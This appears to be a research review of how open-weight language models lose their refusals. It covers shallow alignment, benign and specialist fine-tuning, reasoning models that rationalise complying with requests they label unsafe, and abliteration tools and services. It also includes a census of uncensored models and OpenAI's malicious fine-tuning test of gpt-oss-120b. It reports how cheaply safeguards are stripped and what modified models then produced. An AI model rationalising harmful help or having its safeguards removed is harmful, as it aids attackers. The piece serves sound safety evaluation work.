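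The refusals were also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous, so it must have kept most of that knowledge. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this, finding that a model's internal state continues to distinguish harmful from harmless content deep into an answer, even while the model is writing the harmful content.

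Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last layers of the network, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they copied the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the original gap returned. But the last layer's output depends on every earlier layer, so copying it would transfer the refusal decision regardless of which layers produced it. They also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) examined 24 models and found refusal spread widely across layers, especially in models with a trillion parameters. This is compatible with the 2024 results, which concern the first tokens of the answer rather than particular layers.

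Refusal training can be less shallow than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of a standard method still fades after the opening tokens, but presenting the training examples in stages made that effect 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. Deeper training may still not withstand someone determined to undo it, which is a harder problem.

### Losing refusals by accident

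Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, then gave each model 330 requests from 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the most harmful grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, had a similar but smaller effect. Malware and fraud were among the worst-affected categories.

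Qi, Panda and colleagues in 2024 and Guo and colleagues in 2026 used the same collection of harmful requests, and their results vary enormously:

| Year | Model | Harmless training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
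| 2024 | Gemma 1.1 7B | Summaries of conversations | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |

The alarming 75.4% figure came from rough training that also cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Few people would publish a model that had lost so much. LoRA, a method that needs less computing power, did not measurably weaken refusals with 100 training examples. With 5,000 examples it weakened them a great deal, while MMLU fell by only three points. This is more worrying, because a volunteer who checked only the model's general ability would see little wrong. The effect also depends on the model. With Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA on 5,000 examples raised the rate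 of harmful answers only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even in a model that gave no harmful answers when tested. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 on 256 extra safety examples, which reduced its rate of harmful answers to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7%, worse than the ordinary version. Evidently, the model had only a small margin of safety despite its 0% score.

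Researchers disagree about which part of fine-tuning weakens refusals. One explanation is that a minority of harmless examples happen to push the weights in the opposite direction from refusal training. If those examples were the only cause, leaving them out would solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 least troublesome examples, as ranked by two published methods. Harmful answers made up 52.7% of the total with one method and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing the data carefully helps, but almost any training seems to move the model away from refusing.

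*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that the measured drop in safety varied, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and the randomness of the model's answers. A percentage from one run on one model can therefore show that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but not how much it typically weakens them.

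Specialist training can be riskier than general training, since the specialist material may itself be dangerous. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 54,928 questions and answers about computer security. The models learned the subject, with Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of 10,000 security questions rising from 71% to 89%. But all seven also became easier to attack in every category they tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model through the text it reads, fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 means fully secure. The dataset mixed realistic malicious samples, written as harmless pseudocode, with ordinary lessons on security, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The case is still realistic, because a company that wants a model to analyze malware has to include malware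 in the training data.

### Models that learn to reason

The volunteers who copied R1's reasoning were training for mathematics and code, but many of their models also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek's distilled models and s1.1, the version of s1 trained on R1's traces. Before reasoning training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterward, they complied with 60% to 95%. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 2 on a five-point scale, so their percentages aren't comparable with those from 2023, which counted only answers graded 5.

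When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether the same requests were safe, the models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Many still found reasons to help. A model asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defenses, although the user hadn't said so. Reasoning like this accompanied between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers. The researchers searched s1.1's thousand training examples for phrases typical of this reasoning and found none.

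The more likely cause is that training on problems where the right response is always to find an answer makes a model more inclined to give one. R1's traces can't be the only cause, because models trained with reinforcement learning alone behaved the same way. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data raised its refusal rate above 95% without making it worse at math. Volunteers could therefore avoid much of this loss with little extra data, if they knew to look for it.

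Refusals in reasoning models also depend less on the first words of the final answer. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed that R1 usually settles whether to refuse while it is reasoning. They also found that DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model did worse on all four safety tests than the Llama 3.3 model it came from. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad test of prohibited requests, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on a test of misusing a code-running tool. Llama 3.3 was already weak on the other two tests, so its scores had less room to fall.

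Reasoning training doesn't always make a model less safe. On the broad test, R1 gave safe responses 51.6% of the time, against 38.8% for DeepSeek's earlier chat model V3, perhaps because R1's last training stage rewarded harmless answers. But R1 did much worse than V3 on the code-running test, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that it was substantially less safe overall. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026), two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers 54% to 58% of the time, against 6% to 22% for small models without reasoning training. A third reasoning model gave unsafe answers 15% to 18% of the time, but it often failed to produce a complete answer.

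*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reported a much smaller loss. DeepSeek's distilled models were only 2.17 percentage points worse than their starting models at identifying risky content in Chinese. This doesn't conflict with Yong and Bach's result, because the task tests recognition, which they also found intact. A developer who checks only whether a model recognizes dangerous requests could miss the loss of refusals.

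### Removing refusals on purpose

People can cheaply remove a model's refusals through further training or direct edits to the weights. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests for less than $0.20. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2026) that removing nearly all refusals from an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters had cost under $200. His organization sent terrorism-related requests to two versions with their refusals removed, and one complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%.

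Some people have legitimate reasons to remove a model's refusals. Courts need translations and summaries of violent or sexual evidence, and a model may refuse to produce them or quietly tone them down. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that removing refusals cut the share of summaries with softened content from 12.3% to 3.7%, although the graders agreed only moderately about what counted as softening. The modified model also stopped refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

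### Do modified models keep their abilities?

Makers of refusal-removed versions often advertise that the model loses its refusals and nothing else. Standard tests mostly support this claim. In the court study, scores for general knowledge, common sense and following instructions changed by at most one point. But the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 7.1 points.

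Standard tests are a poor measure of judgement, however. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a refusal-removed version of each by the same maker. All four models read identical briefings on 60 Warsaw shares over 18 weeks and predicted whether each share would rise or fall. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 predictions. Neither original model ever refused the task, so any difference had to be a side effect of removing refusals.

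The modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both gaps persisted in weeks when the market fell. When the models had to argue against their own predictions, the modified Gemma used 2.7 words of doubt per 100 words, down from 3.7 for the original, and the modified Qwen used 1.3, down from 3.5. Stated confidence fell very slightly for Gemma and rose by 0.11 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the original nor the modified models showed any skill at predicting share prices. The modified models still followed the required format, although Gemma was somewhat vaguer about what would change its prediction.

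This is good evidence that removing refusals can alter unrelated behavior, but it is narrow. Fafuła tested one maker's versions on one task, in Polish, with the models in one role. The experiment also showed how easily a study of community models can go wrong. The modified Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the first run. An earlier pilot had compared versions quantized with different software, and the clean test overturned its conclusion about confidence. Careless packaging may therefore cause some of the odd behavior that users attribute to missing refusals.

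The risk of misuse depends largely on whether a modified model can still give competent help, which the rate of harmful answers doesn't measure. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama 3.1 model that Guo and colleagues tested gave harmful answers 71.2% of the time but scored 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Such a model would be of little use for most tasks. Gentler methods preserve far more capability. Distilled reasoning models may even become more capable of harm as they lose refusals. Zhou and colleagues looked at requests where both the 70-billion-parameter distilled model and the Llama model it was built from gave unsafe answers, and automated graders rated the distilled model's answers as more helpful.

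Very large models are more expensive to modify and may be harder to modify cleanly. Hadley describes direct removal of refusals at the largest scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance. A refusal mechanism spread over many layers would help explain this. But Hadetskyi and colleagues selectively removed refusals about cybersecurity from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

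## How many versions without refusals exist, and who makes them?

By early March 2026, Hugging Face held about 3,500 original models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, along with more than 8,000 repackaged copies. These figures come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), a census by the security research company 10a Labs. Such models are well under 1% of the two million or more on the site. Most makers appear to be hobbyists, who usually start from a Llama or Qwen model small enough to run at home, but companies now sell access to larger models with refusals removed.

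### Counting the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that tend to go with missing refusals, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages on which people publish a model's files or a dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into five groups:

- 3,471 originals, whose makers had removed the refusals themselves
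- 8,164 compressed copies of such models, mostly in formats for home computers
- 547 merges with other models
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards
- 5,367 false positives

That makes 2.4 copies for every original, but most of the copies are of a few originals. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average about two.

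About 57% of the modified models are built on Western models and 38% on Chinese ones. Another 1% are built on models from other countries, and 10a Labs could not trace the last 4%. Where it could identify the base model, Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of the Western group, Google's Gemma for 17% and Mistral's models for 15%. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group, so Llama and Qwen each supply about 30% of the total. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks producers chose Qwen because it was popular and easy to get, not because it was Chinese. About 41% of the modified models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card.

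The true total could be higher or lower. 10a Labs never compared GPT-5's labels with human ones, so nobody knows how many are wrong. It also counted repositories, and two repositories can hold the same weights. But a keyword search misses models whose makers don't advertise that they removed refusals, and the census left out private repositories and other sites such as China's ModelScope. Including those other sites may not add many models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that a third of the refusal-removed models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms, so much of what those sites hold is probably the same.

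### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs distinguishes the people who remove refusals from the people who repackage the results. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistribute. Most producers (61%) published a single model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all originals. One of those accounts modified models from 72 base families in 79 days.

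Redistribution depends on far fewer people. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest, with 2,905, describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public, which have led to about 3,000 discussions. The second made 936 copies, choosing models whose names or descriptions mentioned missing refusals, and has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The third belongs to a student who made 364 of the copies, out of more than 26,000 conversions overall, and claims to be part of the largest account's team. If that is right, a single team made about 40% of all the copies.

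10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. A producer uploads a modified model, often at full size, and a redistributor converts it to run on home computers, sometimes because a user has asked. Neither needs to know how to do the other's work. The model also becomes harder to withdraw because redistributors keep copies in their own accounts.

Downloads are even more concentrated. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) covers 1,303 accounts that hosted modified models. The top five drew 60.6% of the downloads, and the top twenty drew 85.8%. The largest redistributor in the 10a Labs census was also the largest in this earlier data, with 21.5% of downloads.

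### What automation changed

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how a model works inside and the ability to write code. The number of new versions without refusals jumped that November, after the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates the job. The tool uses a method called "abliteration", which edits the model's weights directly instead of training it on new examples.

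Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the preceding 22 months, but published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Roughly 1,500 of the 3,471 originals therefore appeared in the last sixth of the period that 10a Labs studied. The number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. About 49% of those who used the tool stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

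The tool may not explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of new originals in early 2026 to it, which would be about 180 a month out of 338. That leaves more than 150 a month, well above the earlier rate of 89. Some of these may also have been made with the tool, because 21% of the originals in the census show no sign of how they were made. But other producers may have become more active too, perhaps because the base models had improved or the subject was attracting attention.

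The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of a Financial Times article from May 2026, reports that the Financial Times used the tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The article doesn't say what computer was used, which matters because the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB even at 4 bits. The modified model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

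Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. This is plausible, since downloading a model of moderate size and running the tool can each take only minutes. He also said that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models, which together had been downloaded 13 million times. The figure of 3,500 is hard to reconcile with the census, which found only about 1,500 originals, made with any tool, published between his tool's release and early March. Either production more than doubled that spring, or 10a Labs missed many models, or Weidmann's figure includes repackaged copies.

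Alice had published a larger test the month before. In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), the company applied the tool to six models and gave each version 110 dangerous requests about weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The originals consistently refused. The modified versions complied with 96% to 100% of the requests, and NVIDIA's Nemotron, which had originally refused every request, complied with all of them. Orr, who co-founded Alice, concludes that strong safety training gave a model no extra resistance. The test covered only six models, but the result agrees with the fine-tuning experiments, in which a model with a perfect score also lost most of its refusals.

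Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, said that a laptop costing about $400 can run the tool, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report. That can be true only of small models. Large ones take longer, but Adam Hadley writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it rigorously tests its own before launch.

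### Why the totals differ

Sokhansanj's dataset contains 8,608 repositories of modified models as of September 2025. That count combines originals and copies and includes models from 2023, so it can't be compared directly with 10a Labs' later count of 3,471. The comparable 10a Labs total, which covers originals and compressed copies, is 11,635.

Sokhansanj's search was also broader. Its terms included "roleplay" and "jailbreak", and a model made for role-play may have kept its refusals. One of the ten accounts with the most models in the dataset is called AlignmentResearch, so the results probably include some safety experiments too. Sokhansanj filtered out image and speech models but had no step like the one in which GPT-5 rejected 30% of 10a Labs' candidates.

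A label such as "uncensored" does not guarantee that a model will comply with every request. Sokhansanj tested some of the modified models with requests about subjects such as election disinformation, crime and harassment. The modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, compared with 18.8% for five unmodified models. The rates in Alice's test may be much higher because the requests were different, or because Alice modified the models itself with a newer tool instead of using ones already on the site.

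Lin and colleagues used a different method and arrived at a total of 11,598 models without refusals. Many repositories don't mention refusals but do list the model and data they came from. The researchers built a network of 17,104 models and their datasets, labelled 1,218 models as having no refusals, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest from their connections. For example, if a model without refusals is fine-tuned on harmful data, the resulting model very likely lacks refusals too. This method can find models that a keyword search would miss.

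They checked a random sample of 84 models and found that all of them produced harmful content. With no errors in 84, the true error rate is probably below 3.6%, so their labels have better support than those of 10a Labs. But the check can't show how many models the program overlooked. Their definition is also much broader, because it covers any model without safeguards, including base models that never had any. Their list therefore includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads, and any of its descendants whose makers didn't add refusals.

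NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models as abliterated in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That number leaves out models whose makers removed refusals by fine-tuning.

| Source | Models counted | Latest data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Any model without safeguards, including base models | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Originals and copies that match keywords | September 2025 | 8,608 |
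| 10a Labs | Originals only | March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals and compressed copies | March 2026 | 11,635 |
| WXXI News | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Models made with his tool | May 2026 | Over 3,500 |

By the best estimate, people have removed a model's refusals and published the result 3,471 times, but that figure is now out of date. If producers had continued at 338 a month, the total would have passed 6,000 by November 2026.

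None of these totals measures how much the models are used. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole dataset, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person may download a model many times, for instance whenever they rent a new server, while a hosting company can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

### Companies that sell access

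Hobbyists and companies supply each other with models without refusals. Venice.ai offers 144 models through its programming interface, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another is a version of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash made with Weidmann's tool. Venice's prices for text models without refusals start at $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 English words). The company also paid the creator of a popular family of refusal-removed models to modify a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which Venice says refuses only 2.2% of requests. Redistributors, including the two largest in the census, then repackaged that model in 73 versions.

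Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, has made the absence of refusals its main selling point. In September 2026 it launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released a month earlier, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers can use it through a web browser or a programming interface, so they don't need the skill to modify a large model or the hardware to run one. Hadley had warned that such a service would remove any protection that a very large model's size offers.

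The company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, a spokesperson told Gizmodo. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, adds that customers can apply a moderation layer with their own rules and that the company is working on ways to prevent violence. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

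Abliteration.ai says on its website that removing refusals changes nothing else in the model, including its reasoning and coding ability. Fafuła's share-prediction experiment gives reason to doubt this. The two modified models made more optimistic predictions and justified them at greater length, and a decline in their ability to follow instructions doesn't explain these changes. The modified GLM-5.3 might behave differently from those two models, but a customer can't assume that only its refusals have changed.

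### Makers' reasons and critics' replies

Annoyance at needless refusals is probably the easiest motive to understand. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about biology and computer security, and Gizmodo thinks Abliteration.ai is aiming at developers with this complaint. Courts that need summaries of violent evidence have a similar problem. Gizmodo argues that abandoning safeguards altogether is a reckless response to excessive refusals. Developers can remove only certain refusals, as the removal of Kimi K2's cybersecurity refusals showed, but a model changed in this way can also be misused.

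Abliteration.ai says its service is for security work. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, told TechCrunch that defenders need to model attackers' behavior to "move as fast as possible". Some critics partly agree. Schwartz said models without safeguards can help with security research and with catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska, said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Some security firms find the modified models valuable for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The argument also depends on who the customers are, and a company without robust identity checks can't tell a defender from an attacker. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm.

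Fiction accounts for some of the demand. Ordinary models may refuse to write sexual or violent scenes between adults, and Venice sells a model specifically for role-play at $0.50 per million input tokens. But removing refusals across the board also allows abuse stories like those the modified Gemma produced. Abliteration.ai blocks descriptions of child sexual abuse, apparently for this reason.

Users often mention privacy, which is a reason to run a model at home but not to remove its refusals, because an unmodified open-weight model run there is just as private. The two go together in practice because a person who wants to discuss something embarrassing or legally delicate may want both a model that will answer and a computer that no company can monitor. A customer who uses a modified model through a hosted service gives up that privacy.

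Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company, sells versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B from which it has removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics. The company argues that these restrictions steer users toward a state-approved account of events and make the original models unreliable for journalism and policy research. This aim is narrower than making a model comply with every request, and it shows that not everyone who modifies refusals wants help with something dangerous. The claim that the new versions are as accurate as the originals comes from the company itself.

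Weidmann objects to developers' control as such. He told NPR that an AI model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. In his view, a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Abliteration.ai's limits complicate this argument a little, because the company promises a model that never refuses but still has to decide what to prohibit. Weidmann's tool avoids that problem by leaving the choice to whoever runs it.

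Hunter thinks the comparison with a search engine misses what worries him most, the encouragement that some modified models give. Search engines don't usually encourage their users in this way. He described the models' "bubbly persona" as they praised a user's idea of building a bomb, and said that this could push an isolated person further toward violence. His evidence is a set of demonstrations, not a study of users.

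Other critics object more to companies selling these models than to hobbyists making them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market in which companies resell popular models with the safeguards removed. Weidmann is working to keep his tool available even if sites like Hugging Face take modified models down.

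## How can a developer test a model that strangers will modify?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually sends it dangerous requests and reports how often it refuses. This works well enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because customers use the version the developer tested. But people can remove an open-weight model's refusals in minutes, and then only its knowledge and skill limit the help it can give. To find out what strangers could do with the model, the developer has to remove the refusals before testing it.

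### What a refusal test leaves out

A model gives useful help with a harmful task only if it agrees to answer and also gets the answer right:

useful harmful answers = share of requests answered × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose model A answers 1% of dangerous requests and gets 60% of its answers right, while model B answers 50% and gets 10% right. As released, A gives correct help with 0.6% of requests and B with 5%, so A looks about eight times safer. If someone removes both models' refusals, A gives correct help with 60% of requests and B with 10%.

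OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b show how much modifying a model can change its results. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero as shipped, because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

Refusal scores also vary widely between tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares several models on two safety tests, where higher scores mean safer behavior. On StrongREJECT, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 99.5% and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 98.7%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, K2.5 scored 54.1% and Fable 5 scored 96.0%. A developer who reported only the first test could present K2.5 as the safer model. Both tests used K2.5 as Moonshot released it, so neither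 measured what a modified version could do. Outsiders can modify a model and retest it, as Yong and colleagues did in their independent evaluation of K2.5 in April 2026, but by then it is too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in areas where it might do severe harm, then compared it with other models.

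OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI left out self-improvement because gpt-oss-120b was far below that threshold. It asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach High in the other two areas, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

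The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. That last assumption rests more on expertise than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek used for R1, that would cost $4.2 million, still a seven-figure sum. The attacker would also need the data and experience to make the training run succeed.

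The team first removed the model's refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The team then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, they gave the model specialist training and taught it to use a web browser better. They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

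| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

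The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. In OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss-120b, o3 came first on that test too. Every model did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. On the published procedures, for instance, no model reached the median expert's score of 42%. This matters because a novice whose experiment fails needs help working out what went wrong.

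Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the web browser. Removing refusals is cheap, and anyone who runs a model can connect it to a browser, so an attacker with much less money than the wealthy one in their scenario might get much of the same benefit.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, using roughly half as much of several biology datasets. But gpt-oss-120b did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, so the filtering seems to have removed little capability.

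### Why the cybersecurity training achieved so little

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and scored the model on whether it solved each one at least once in 12 attempts. This kind of score can make a model look more reliable than it is. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

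1 − (1 − p)¹²

A model that succeeds on only 5% of its attempts would therefore solve the challenge 46% of the time under this rule.

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better than both. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to combine several steps into a complete attack, and every model scored 0% without help.

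One reason for the small gain is that the original model never refused any of the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not help. The browser also helped little, since the model didn't try to use it in 74% of its attempts and found useful information in only 4%. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these skills, and a few hundred more challenges didn't fix the problem.

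The team tried several other ways to raise the score, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated that with repeated attempts alone, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public source code for flaws on a private computer, but hundreds of failures on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

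OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing group METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The review led OpenAI to add a test of unpublished laboratory procedures, which was useful because a model may have been trained on the published ones.

### From the scores to the release

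OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either area, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also judged that the model did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and the company published the weights.

The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the scores, since OpenAI had placed o3 below High and the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3. But a capability threshold doesn't account for how much less control a developer has over a downloadable model than a hosted one. Arguably, a developer should accept less capability in a model it can never withdraw. The margin was not large, either. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology.

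The second conclusion depends on slightly uneven comparisons, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but not the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models. Wallace and colleagues point out that their results therefore underestimate what those models could do at worst. This supports the decision to release gpt-oss-120b, because its true lead was probably smaller than measured. It also means that OpenAI did not find out how dangerous the existing open-weight models were.

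Two models with equal scores can also differ in how many people are able to use them. The files for gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 GB, and it runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which would take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each. A smaller model that only matches K2 on a biology test can still give many more people access to that level of ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone and that the ease of running or fine-tuning a model could matter too.

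### When each release becomes the next baseline

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release decision. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, keeping the new one private prevents little harm. This becomes a problem when every developer reasons this way, because each release raises the level of capability that the next developer can match.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20 points below the level at which it would give novices serious help with a weapon. Each new developer accepts an increase of up to 3 points over the best existing model, because the test's margin of error is about that large. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the best model scores 21 points higher and is above the dangerous level, although every developer could truthfully report that its own model made no significant difference.

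The baseline changed even during OpenAI's test. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally better than R1-0528, but the two newer models were competitive with the fine-tuned model. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss-120b would have looked like a clearer advance.

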